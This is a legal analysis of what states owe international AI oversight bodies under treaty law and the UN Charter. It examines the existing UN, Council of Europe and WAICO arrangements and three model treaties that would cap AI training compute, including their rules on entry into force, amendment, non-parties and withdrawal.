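# What States Owe an International AI Oversight Body: Cooperation, Non-Obstruction and Consultation under Treaty Law and the UN Charter

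## The AI bodies that exist or are proposed, and the law that governs them

An international AI oversight body is an organisation or treaty organ that monitors what states and companies do with artificial intelligence. States that join the treaty creating such a body take on duties to cooperate with it, not to obstruct its work, and to consult one another when doubts arise about whether a party is complying. Most experience with such duties comes from arms control, above all from the inspection of nuclear plants and chemical factories, and little so far comes from AI. As of early December 2026, no global body has the right to enter a data centre or an AI laboratory. The existing arrangements are two UN forums, two recent treaties and some voluntary pledges. Researchers have written model treaties for stronger oversight.

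A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that international law governs. A state usually joins in two steps. It signs, which fixes the text and signals an intention to join, and later ratifies (or "accepts" or "approves") the treaty, which is its consent to be bound. Most treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications, and a state becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it. A signatory that has not ratified owes far less, roughly a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. This difference matters for AI because both of the AI treaties now open to states have many signatures and very few ratifications.

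Some treaties also create an international organisation with a legal personality separate from its members'. After a UN mediator was killed in Jerusalem, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, advised in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) that the UN could bring a claim in its own name against the state responsible. A state can therefore owe a duty to an organisation itself, not only to its other members.

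Organisations that oversee a technology tend to have the same three organs. A conference of all the parties meets every year or so to decide policy and the budget, normally with one vote per state. A smaller council meets more often and handles questions of compliance. A technical secretariat, led by a director-general, employs the permanent staff and the inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has this structure, with 41 states on its council. So does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose council is a 35-member Board of Governors. A cheaper arrangement is a treaty that creates only a conference, where the parties can question one another but have no inspectors to send.

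### What exists now

A state's obligations to an AI body depend first on the instrument that created it. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, created two bodies by resolution: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of resolution 79/325 of 26 August, sets the terms for both. At the launch that September, Secretary-General António Guterres described the Panel as 40 experts who would assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Dialogue was to be the forum where every country has a seat, informed by the Panel's assessments, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.

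Neither body has power over a state. Assembly resolutions are recommendations to the members, except on the UN's internal business such as its budget, so a government that ignores a question from the Panel breaks no obligation to it. The Assembly can also reshape or close both bodies with another vote. This legal basis does get states to attend. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) relays a Reuters account of a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, where the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs and China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

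The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. On 17 May 2024 it adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, to which each party must report, but no council or inspectorate.

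The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but only one ratification. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. No state owes the conference a report until the convention enters into force.

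Once in force, the convention will not impose the same obligations on every party. Under Article 3, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from their activities through "other appropriate measures". This choice matters a great deal because private firms build most AI. The declarations in the Dutch database already differ. Norway will apply the convention's substantive chapters to private actors, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

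China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the treaty establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation, with its seat in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes international cooperation and global governance on AI so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all 29 signatories, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Serbia. The Business Times' opinion article *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed.

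More signatures followed within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Georgia had signed the Council of Europe convention two years earlier, so the two memberships overlap slightly. By November there were 38 signatories.

The Chinese ministry calls the signatories founding members, but signature and membership are different in treaty law, and states have been slower to consent to be bound. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, in a session that Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) covered. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to ratify and that the organisation was still in preparation, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*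 (2026). The Russian government then accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November. China receives the notice as depositary, the government that keeps the original text and the record of who has joined.

It is uncertain whether the agreement is now in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but elsewhere gives it as the date the Russian decree took effect. The date seems more likely to be the decree's. Press reports mention acceptances only by China and Russia, and few multilateral treaties enter into force with only two, though no legal rule prevents it.

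WAICO is an organisation, but on its announced terms it is not an oversight body. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The RCC is a regional communications body to which six of the original signatories belong. Nobody has announced a power to monitor or inspect. Members would presumably owe WAICO their dues and some participation. The Business Times article argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. That may well be right, since governments and firms often adopt technical standards that nobody enforces, but this kind of influence is different from an inspector's.

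Voluntary pledges are the loosest arrangement. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth". Company executives signed another voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September. The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

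Neither pledge is a treaty, though a document's title does not determine whether it is one. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ found that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement because of the commitments the ministers made in them. The White House Accord is not a treaty because its counterparties are companies, and the court held in *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952) that a contract between a government and a foreign corporation is not a treaty. If a company breaks a commitment under the Accord, no other state has a claim under treaty law.

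Guterres called for a firmer arrangement on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown. He proposed an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible, independent oversight mechanisms, according to the Emirates news agency WAM (2026). The Brussels Times gives next year as the deadline. Guterres said that national approaches need not follow one model, and he did not specify whether the framework should be a treaty. Without a treaty or a binding UN Security Council decision, the oversight would depend on each government's goodwill.

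### Three model treaties

The most detailed proposals for a body with real powers come from private authors. No government has introduced any of the three below in negotiations, and they bind nobody. They are useful because they contain actual clauses and because each has a different rule for who decides.

The earliest proposal is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. Parties to the treaty would prohibit AI systems built with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and regulate those built with between 10^21 and 10^24. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step on a computer, and the number of steps used to build a system is a rough proxy for what the system can do.

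Miotti's treaty creates no agency, but Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith to establish one that would verify compliance, do research and adjust the two thresholds. In the meantime, a conference of the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. The articles on that conference contain no voting rule. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities", which the draft does not identify. Suspected cases of dangerous development would go directly to the UN Security Council. The treaty is drafted much like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to start without an inspectorate like the one the earlier treaty could rely on, which had already existed for a decade.

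The other two come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and appears on the book's website. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, so this report calls it the Agency draft. The agency would have a conference in which every party has one vote, an Executive Council of 15, and a Technical Secretariat. The conference would elect council members, adopt the budget and consider compliance matters that the council reports to it.

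Five of the fifteen council seats belong to the permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with regional balance. No member has a veto. If all fifteen vote, eight can approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request), even if all five permanent members oppose it. Appointing the director-general takes a two-thirds majority, which the ten elected members could just reach on their own. China and the United States seem unlikely to accept these rules for their own data centres.

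The director-general would also have the unusual power to change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research with immediate effect where delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a fast track for technical changes, but a party has 90 days to object before a change is approved. Under the Agency draft, a state could be bound by a new obligation that no government had yet voted on. The speed of AI development is a serious justification for this power, but a party would be consenting in advance to duties whose content it cannot know.

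In the annotations, the writers call themselves "not well-versed in international law", offer the text as an illustration, and expect that several separate treaties would be used in practice. The lack of expertise shows in places. For example, the commentary attributes a Board of Governors to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Board belongs to the IAEA under that agency's Statute. Such errors do not damage the design, but they are a reason to treat the draft's wording as a starting point for lawyers.

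MIRI's second text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Under this Coalition draft, those two states would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others with significant power or leverage over AI. Other countries could join the coalition without gaining a seat on the council. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification.

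The council would start with only two members, so every decision would need the consent of both. Scher and colleagues defend the small number by arguing that an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties must consent to a change. This advantage disappears if the two fall out, because the council then cannot act. The most likely cause of such a dispute is a suspicion that one of them is cheating. This may be why the draft relies heavily on each side's own intelligence-gathering and promises to accommodate it. The other parties would be in a weaker position than under the Agency draft, because they would owe duties to a body in which they might have no vote. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

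### The layers of law

Several bodies of law would apply at once to whichever design states adopted. The first is the founding treaty, which sets out what each party must do, what the organs may decide and whether their decisions are binding. An organisation also develops its own rules over time, such as rules of procedure, inspection manuals and settled practice, and these can matter as much as the treaty.

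General treaty law applies where the treaty has no rule of its own. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties collects the rules on how states make, interpret, amend and end treaties. Article 5 extends these rules to treaties that found international organisations, subject to the organisation's own rules. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party state without that state's consent. The Agency draft would place duties only on its parties, but it would certainly affect non-parties too. It would deny them access to AI chips and commit the parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states.

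More than 110 states are parties to the Vienna Convention, including China. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, and France is not a party either. The Convention would therefore not apply as a treaty between the two leading members of an American-Chinese agreement like the Coalition draft. This makes less practical difference than one might expect, because the US government accepts much of the Convention as a statement of customary law, which binds the United States even without ratification.

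Customary international law is the general practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. It binds even states that have signed no treaty, except those that persistently objected to a rule while it was forming. It supplies most of the law on the consequences of a breach. It also governs relations that the Vienna Convention does not cover, including those with the EU, because that 1969 convention applies only to treaties between states, and the 1986 convention for international organisations has never entered into force.

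Customary international law does not require states to accept oversight. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that the only rules limiting the level of a sovereign state's armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. The case concerned weapons, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to data centres. A state that has joined no AI treaty therefore has no general duty to admit an AI inspector, however alarming its projects look to other states.

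Under Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945), a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other agreement. An AI treaty therefore cannot release its parties from, for example, the Charter's ban on the use of force or a binding decision of the Security Council. Article 102 requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and no party can invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, including the ICJ.

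### Inside the UN, beside it or outside it

The Charter distinguishes between types of institution that newspapers call "UN agencies", and these distinctions would affect an AI body's membership, funding and access to the Security Council. A UN organ is part of the United Nations itself. The Charter creates the principal organs, such as the General Assembly and the Security Council, and these can set up subsidiary organs by their own decision, without a separate treaty for states to ratify. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are part of the United Nations itself.

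A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization or the International Telecommunication Union, is a separate organisation with its own treaty, members and budget. Article 57 of the Charter describes such agencies as bodies that governments have created by agreement, with wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council negotiates an agreement linking the agency to the UN, and the General Assembly approves it. The Council may then coordinate the agency's work through consultation and recommendations, but it cannot give the agency orders. Joining the UN does not make a state a member of the agency.

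The IAEA has its own Statute, which entered into force in 1957, and a relationship agreement with the UN from the same year, but it is not a specialized agency under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. Those articles concern economic and social cooperation, a poor fit for an agency whose work touches on nuclear weapons. The IAEA reports every year to the General Assembly and, where a matter concerns international peace and security, directly to the Security Council. Reporting directly to the Council is as important a part of the model for an "IAEA for AI" as the inspectors its advocates often have in mind, because the Council is the only UN organ that can impose sanctions on a state that shuts inspectors out.

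WAICO has no announced link of either sort. Its commitment to the purposes of the Charter is a statement of values, and Guterres's presence at the signing gave it no status in the UN system. The Agency draft puts the Security Council's permanent members on the agency's council and uses the UN's scale of contributions for its budget, but the article that founds the agency does not tie it to the UN. Such a tie can come later, as it did for the OPCW, which opened in 1997 and signed its relationship agreement with the UN in 2000.

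## When the duties begin, change and end

A state usually owes the new body almost nothing on the day it signs the treaty, because it normally becomes bound only when it later ratifies. Articles 11 to 17 of the Vienna Convention let the negotiating states make signature alone sufficient, but few important treaties do this. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratifying. Unless the treaty has another rule, Article 16 dates consent from when a state exchanges its formal instrument with the others, deposits it with the depositary, or notifies them of it, so a vote in parliament is not normally the decisive act.

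WAICO's members are somewhere between signing and this last step. The Chinese legislature's decision to ratify is a single sentence with no reservation. It does not mention depositing an instrument, and because China is the depositary, outsiders may not notice when it deposits one. Russia's decree orders a notice to Beijing, and only the notice counts internationally.

The date of 26 November that Klerk.ru gives for the agreement instead fits when the decree would have taken effect. The state news agency Sputnik reported that Moscow published the decree on 18 November. Russian government decrees generally take effect once seven days have passed after publication.

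Klerk.ru reports that the Russian foreign ministry has published the agreement. Kazakhstan put a document on the signing out for public comment until 15 July, the day before the ceremony, according to Zakon.kz. But the Chinese and Russian announcements leave out the number of ratifications needed, and members' duties depend on that number. If the agreement does not set a number, then under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound.

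The Coalition draft may have the same gap. Its closing articles cover amendment, review, duration and exit, and they mention entry into force without setting a condition for it. Under the default rule, if only the United States and China had negotiated the agreement, it would enter into force once both had consented. If thirty governments had negotiated it, any one of them could delay it by not consenting. One added line could fix this, but the choice of condition matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications and a wait of 180 days, and it entered into force in 1997, four years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

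Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally, in whole or in part, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree in some other way. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally during the 30 days before it became a party. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before that period ended. States could likewise agree to start counting chips under an AI agreement on the day they sign it.

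Provisional duties are legally binding, even on a state that never ratifies the treaty. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, on energy trade and investment, in 1994 and never ratified it. Arbitrators in The Hague nevertheless held that Russia had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally, and in 2014 they awarded the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos more than $50 billion. Russia challenged the awards in the Dutch courts for a decade and lost. Provisional application is quick to set up and nearly as quick to end. Unless the states involved have agreed otherwise, a state can end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

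### Between signature and entry into force

Unless the treaty applies provisionally, the only duty most signatories owe comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

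This is much less than a duty to comply early. A government that has signed a treaty to return a painting may keep it until the treaty takes effect, but must not burn it. Lawyers disagree about whether a violation requires bad intent and how close the act must come to making the treaty pointless. They mostly agree that the usual violation is an act that deprives the other side of what it bargained for.

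Cases applying Article 18 of the Vienna Convention are rare. In *Opel Austria v. Council* (1997), an EU court annulled a customs duty on Austrian gearboxes. The Council of the European Union had imposed the duty in December 1993, days before a free-trade agreement prohibiting such duties took effect. The agreement's starting date was already known, and the European Communities had deposited their instruments of approval. The court treated Article 18 as an expression of the customary principle of good faith. This matters for WAICO because a customary principle can also bind signatories that are not parties to the Vienna Convention, such as Indonesia and South Africa.

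Whether an act by a WAICO signatory would break Article 18 depends on what the organisation is for. The Chinese account of its aims is broad. Interfax, relaying the Russian government, adds wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe, ethical and trusted AI. Zakon.kz mentions narrowing the technological gap between countries and developing common approaches to regulation, all "exclusively" for civilian purposes.

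Article 18 adds very little for signatories that have not ratified, because hardly anything they do with their own AI could defeat aims like these. If a signatory trains a dangerous model, the organisation can still harmonise standards and run courses. Military AI appears to be outside the organisation's scope. Even a signatory that stops sharing its models with poorer members only makes cooperation less generous. The plausible violations concern the organisation itself, such as a host government taking over the premises and funds set aside for it, or a depositary refusing to accept other states' instruments.

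A treaty that limits AI development would be different, because a signatory could use the waiting period to create what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues define any further training of a system that exists before their agreement enters into force as "post-training", and limit it to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new systems. A company that finished an enormous training run the day before entry into force could therefore keep the result and go on improving it within that allowance, and the incentive to rush would grow as the date approached.

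It is debatable whether Article 18 prohibits the rush. The other signatories would point to the agreement's purpose, which is to stop activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. The government concerned could reply that companies everywhere already train systems above 10^24 FLOP, and that one more would not make the agreement less useful. This reply has some force unless the new system is a major advance. It is much weaker for a state that hides chips during the interval, because the agreement depends on locating the chips, and a secret stock would undermine verification from the start. A freeze on large training runs and chip transfers, applied provisionally from signature, would avoid the argument.

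A signatory can end its obligations under Article 18 simply by declaring that it does not intend to become a party to the treaty. In May 2002 the United States made such a declaration to the UN Secretary-General about the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. Its signature remains on record, but Article 18 no longer binds it with respect to the statute.

### Rules that change after a state has joined

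AI treaties would need frequent revision. A limit expressed in FLOP becomes less strict every year, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation. But a state's treaty obligations ordinarily do not grow without its agreement. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, every party has the right to take part in negotiating a proposed amendment, and an amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it. The old text continues to govern relations between that party and the rest, so two versions of the treaty can exist side by side. Parties to an extradition treaty can tolerate this, but a limit on training runs would be close to useless if China were bound by one version and the United States by another.

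Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and founding treaties often set their own amendment rules. Amendments to the UN Charter bind all members once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified. The IAEA's Statute has a similar two-thirds rule, but a member that dislikes an amendment may leave. A state that joins on these terms agrees in advance that amendments it opposes may bind it.

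The Coalition draft takes this much further. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the members of the Executive Council, at first only two, agree to it. The council must circulate a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council may ignore. They have no right to vote or object, and the amendment needs no further ratification, so their parliaments cannot refuse it. Scher and colleagues describe major revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but under their text the support of two parties is enough.

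Treaty law would permit this, since every party would have agreed to it when it joined, but many governments might be unwilling to join. Brazil or India would be accepting today's limits on AI and any changes that two other governments later agreed between themselves, including changes to the purpose of the articles and the structure of the council. Some governments might also be unable to consent in advance, because their constitutions require legislative approval for each new international obligation.

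Article III gives the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body the same thirty-day emergency power over thresholds and restricted research that the Agency draft provides. If a laboratory in a party state has used 8 × 10^23 FLOP of an approved 9 × 10^23 FLOP run, and the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 5 × 10^23, the run immediately becomes illegal and the government must stop it.

It is unclear whether the United States or China would have to wait out the thirty days. Another paragraph of Article III gives each council member a veto over any decision of the technical body. Read literally, this would let either country cancel an emergency change within the hour, while every other party would have to obey it until the council acted. The drafters may have meant the veto to apply only at the end of the thirty days, but the United States and China both have large AI industries and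 would prefer the literal reading.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how cautious states have been about similar powers. A full amendment requires the support of a majority of all the parties, with none voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. Purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes follow a faster procedure. The OPCW's Director-General assesses the proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council examines it and sends the parties a recommendation. The parties then have 90 days to object. If any party does, the question goes to the conference of all the parties. An approved change takes effect after 180 days.

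Parties first used this procedure to change the convention's lists of chemicals after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury in England. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok nerve agents, which had already killed someone, and Russia made a rival proposal. The parties agreed on both additions, in revised form, in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the three countries made their proposal. A similar delay would make a compute threshold nearly useless, so Scher and colleagues have good reason to want a faster procedure.

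The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) is a more promising model. Its parties can tighten the reduction schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls. If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new schedule binds all parties six months after notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. The parties have adjusted the schedules repeatedly, in practice by consensus.

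This division between numbers and categories would suit an AI treaty. The FLOP ceiling and the cluster size are numbers, and a government can foresee roughly what it is accepting when it lets an official adjust them within a fixed range. Restricted research is a category, and changing its boundaries can immediately make a university department's lawful work a violation. The Coalition draft gives the Director-General the same emergency power over both, and Article III does not limit how far a change may go.

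Even a change that binds a state internationally may have no effect in its domestic law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, made after the United States ratified the treaty, was not law that American judges could enforce. The court ruled this way partly to avoid the constitutional question of whether the United States could delegate law-making to an international body. An American company that ignored an emergency change could make the same argument, unless Congress had already given a US agency the power to implement such changes.

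### States that never join

The Vienna Convention makes it harder to impose duties on non-parties than to give them rights. Under Article 35, a treaty can create an obligation for a non-party only if the parties intend it to and the non-party expressly accepts that obligation in writing. Under Article 36, the parties can give a non-party a right, and the non-party is presumed to assent unless it indicates otherwise. A treaty rule can also bind non-parties once it has become customary law, but an AI treaty would not have enough state practice behind it in its early years.

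This is a serious difficulty for any draft meant to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement between the United States and China alone would only delay matters until the next most capable country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Yet Article I of their draft cannot bind a state outside the coalition, and a non-party may ignore the Executive Council's requests for information under Article X. Parties would promise not to treat "Protective Actions", a term that includes sabotage and military strikes, as provocations. A non-party targeted by such actions would have made no such promise and would keep all its rights under the Charter.

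The parties can still restrict their own conduct in ways that discourage states from staying outside the treaty. For example, each party can take on a duty not to supply AI chips to non-parties, which generally have no right to receive them. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, and every state eventually joined. Restricting chips may put more pressure on non-parties, since so few countries can make the advanced ones. A non-party that belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) could complain, because WTO rules generally prohibit export bans. The parties would then have to rely on the exception for essential security interests.

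Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, fits none of these categories neatly. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan has declared that it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects its facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. They describe Taiwan as a non-party, but the government in Taipei ratified the treaty in 1970, before the UN recognised Beijing as China's representative in 1971. Most states now disregard that ratification. Either way, a written acceptance of specific duties, with inspectors to check them, can achieve most of what membership would where membership is politically impossible.

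Unlike a group of treaty parties, the Security Council can bind every UN member, because each agreed on joining to accept its binding decisions. In resolution 1540 (2004), the Council required every state to adopt laws against the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups, whatever treaties the state had signed. The Council could issue a similar order on AI training. The order would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member, so China or the United States could block it.

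### Leaving

A state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent after consultation (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must then give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56). When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Secretariat replied that the treaty had no exit clause and that withdrawal would need every party's agreement. North Korea is still listed as a party.

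Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal frees a state from performing the treaty in future but does not cancel rights, obligations or legal situations that performance had already created. The state still owes its existing debts and remains responsible for earlier breaches. The treaty can also extend some duties beyond withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, for instance, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves.

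The US exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2026 tested these rules. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues in full for the current financial year. The other members accepted this. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the US government treated the withdrawal as complete on 22 January 2026, although it had not paid roughly $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. On a strict reading, the United States had not met the condition for leaving, and under Article 70 it still owes the money either way. It left nonetheless, and the dues remained unpaid.

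Arms control treaties usually let a state judge for itself whether it has good reason to leave. Under Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of those events. Article X gives the Council no power to refuse the withdrawal, but the notice period gives it time to persuade the state to stay, threaten it or impose sanctions.

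North Korea used this clause twice. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. The Security Council called on it to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. After talks with the United States, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that the suspension was over and that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because only one day of notice remained.

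The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but it has no procedure for suspending the notice period for almost ten years. The better view is that North Korea had revoked its first notice and owed three more months' notice. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty never took a collective position, and they still avoid stating whether North Korea is a member. By April 2003 the disagreement had lost most of its practical importance, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors in December 2002. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal, which it has not done.

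Article XV of the Coalition draft is meant to prevent a repetition. It keeps the "supreme interests" wording almost unchanged but lengthens the notice to twelve months. During that year the departing state must cooperate with efforts to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place all covered chip clusters and assets such as chip-making machinery under council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is anything with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so the duty would apply to an ordinary university's computer room. Article XV of the Agency draft has nearly the same terms but puts the agency in charge of the process.

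The new withdrawal clause is weaker in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. A departing state has to notify only the Coalition Technical Body and need not give reasons, whereas a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must inform the Security Council and explain why. Adding both requirements would have no drawback and would involve the Council early.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The closest parallel is probably in nuclear supply contracts, where some exporters keep the right to demand their material and equipment back if the buyer leaves the safeguards system. In resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council encouraged all exporters to keep this right. A chip-exporting state could write the same right into its sales contracts, which would give it a claim against the buyer independent of the AI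 treaty.

The exit duties are legally sound. They fall due during the notice year, while the state is still a party, so under Article 70 it remains responsible for any failure to perform them after it leaves. However, the draft does not make withdrawal conditional on certification. A government could refuse all cooperation, wait twelve months and leave with its chips. It would owe reparation but would no longer have to comply. A clause could extend membership until the inspectors certify the removal. The WHO case suggests that a determined state would leave anyway, but the other parties could then treat it as a party still in breach.

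Enforcement against the two leading members looks close to impossible under the draft's own rules. The chips must go to a custodian approved by the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If the United States gave notice, it would still sit on the council for the following year and could block every proposed custodian. It would also have a duty to dismantle the largest concentration of AI hardware in the world just when it had decided that its supreme interests required leaving. The Agency draft gives no single state a veto, so it avoids the first problem but not the second.

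The duties are more credible against a smaller state that imports its chips, because suppliers can cut off spare parts and replacements. Physical arrangements made in advance would help more than wording. Scher and colleagues mention shared "killswitches" inside chip clusters, chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, and data centres built in third countries that could seize them, but leave these out of the draft because they go beyond the minimum. Each would take away a departing state's chips without needing its cooperation, but would also require states to accept, on joining, that a rival could switch off part of their economy.

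Heavy exit duties also give a state that is losing faith in the agreement a reason not to announce that it is leaving. Giving notice would trigger the duty to surrender its hardware, whereas violating the agreement secretly would let it keep the hardware until the other parties discovered the breach. Only then could they respond, for example by suspending the treaty. North Korea did announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

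## How a cooperation clause is interpreted

Cooperation clauses in an AI treaty are especially open to dispute, because negotiators tend to settle on words such as "assist" and "reasonable" that each government can read in its own way. Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention set out the rules for interpreting such words. These rules are also customary law, so they apply to states outside the Convention. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the ICJ applied them although Nicaragua was not a party to the Convention and the treaty dated from 1858. A court could also apply them to an agreement between China and the United States, which is not a party either.

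### From the text outwards

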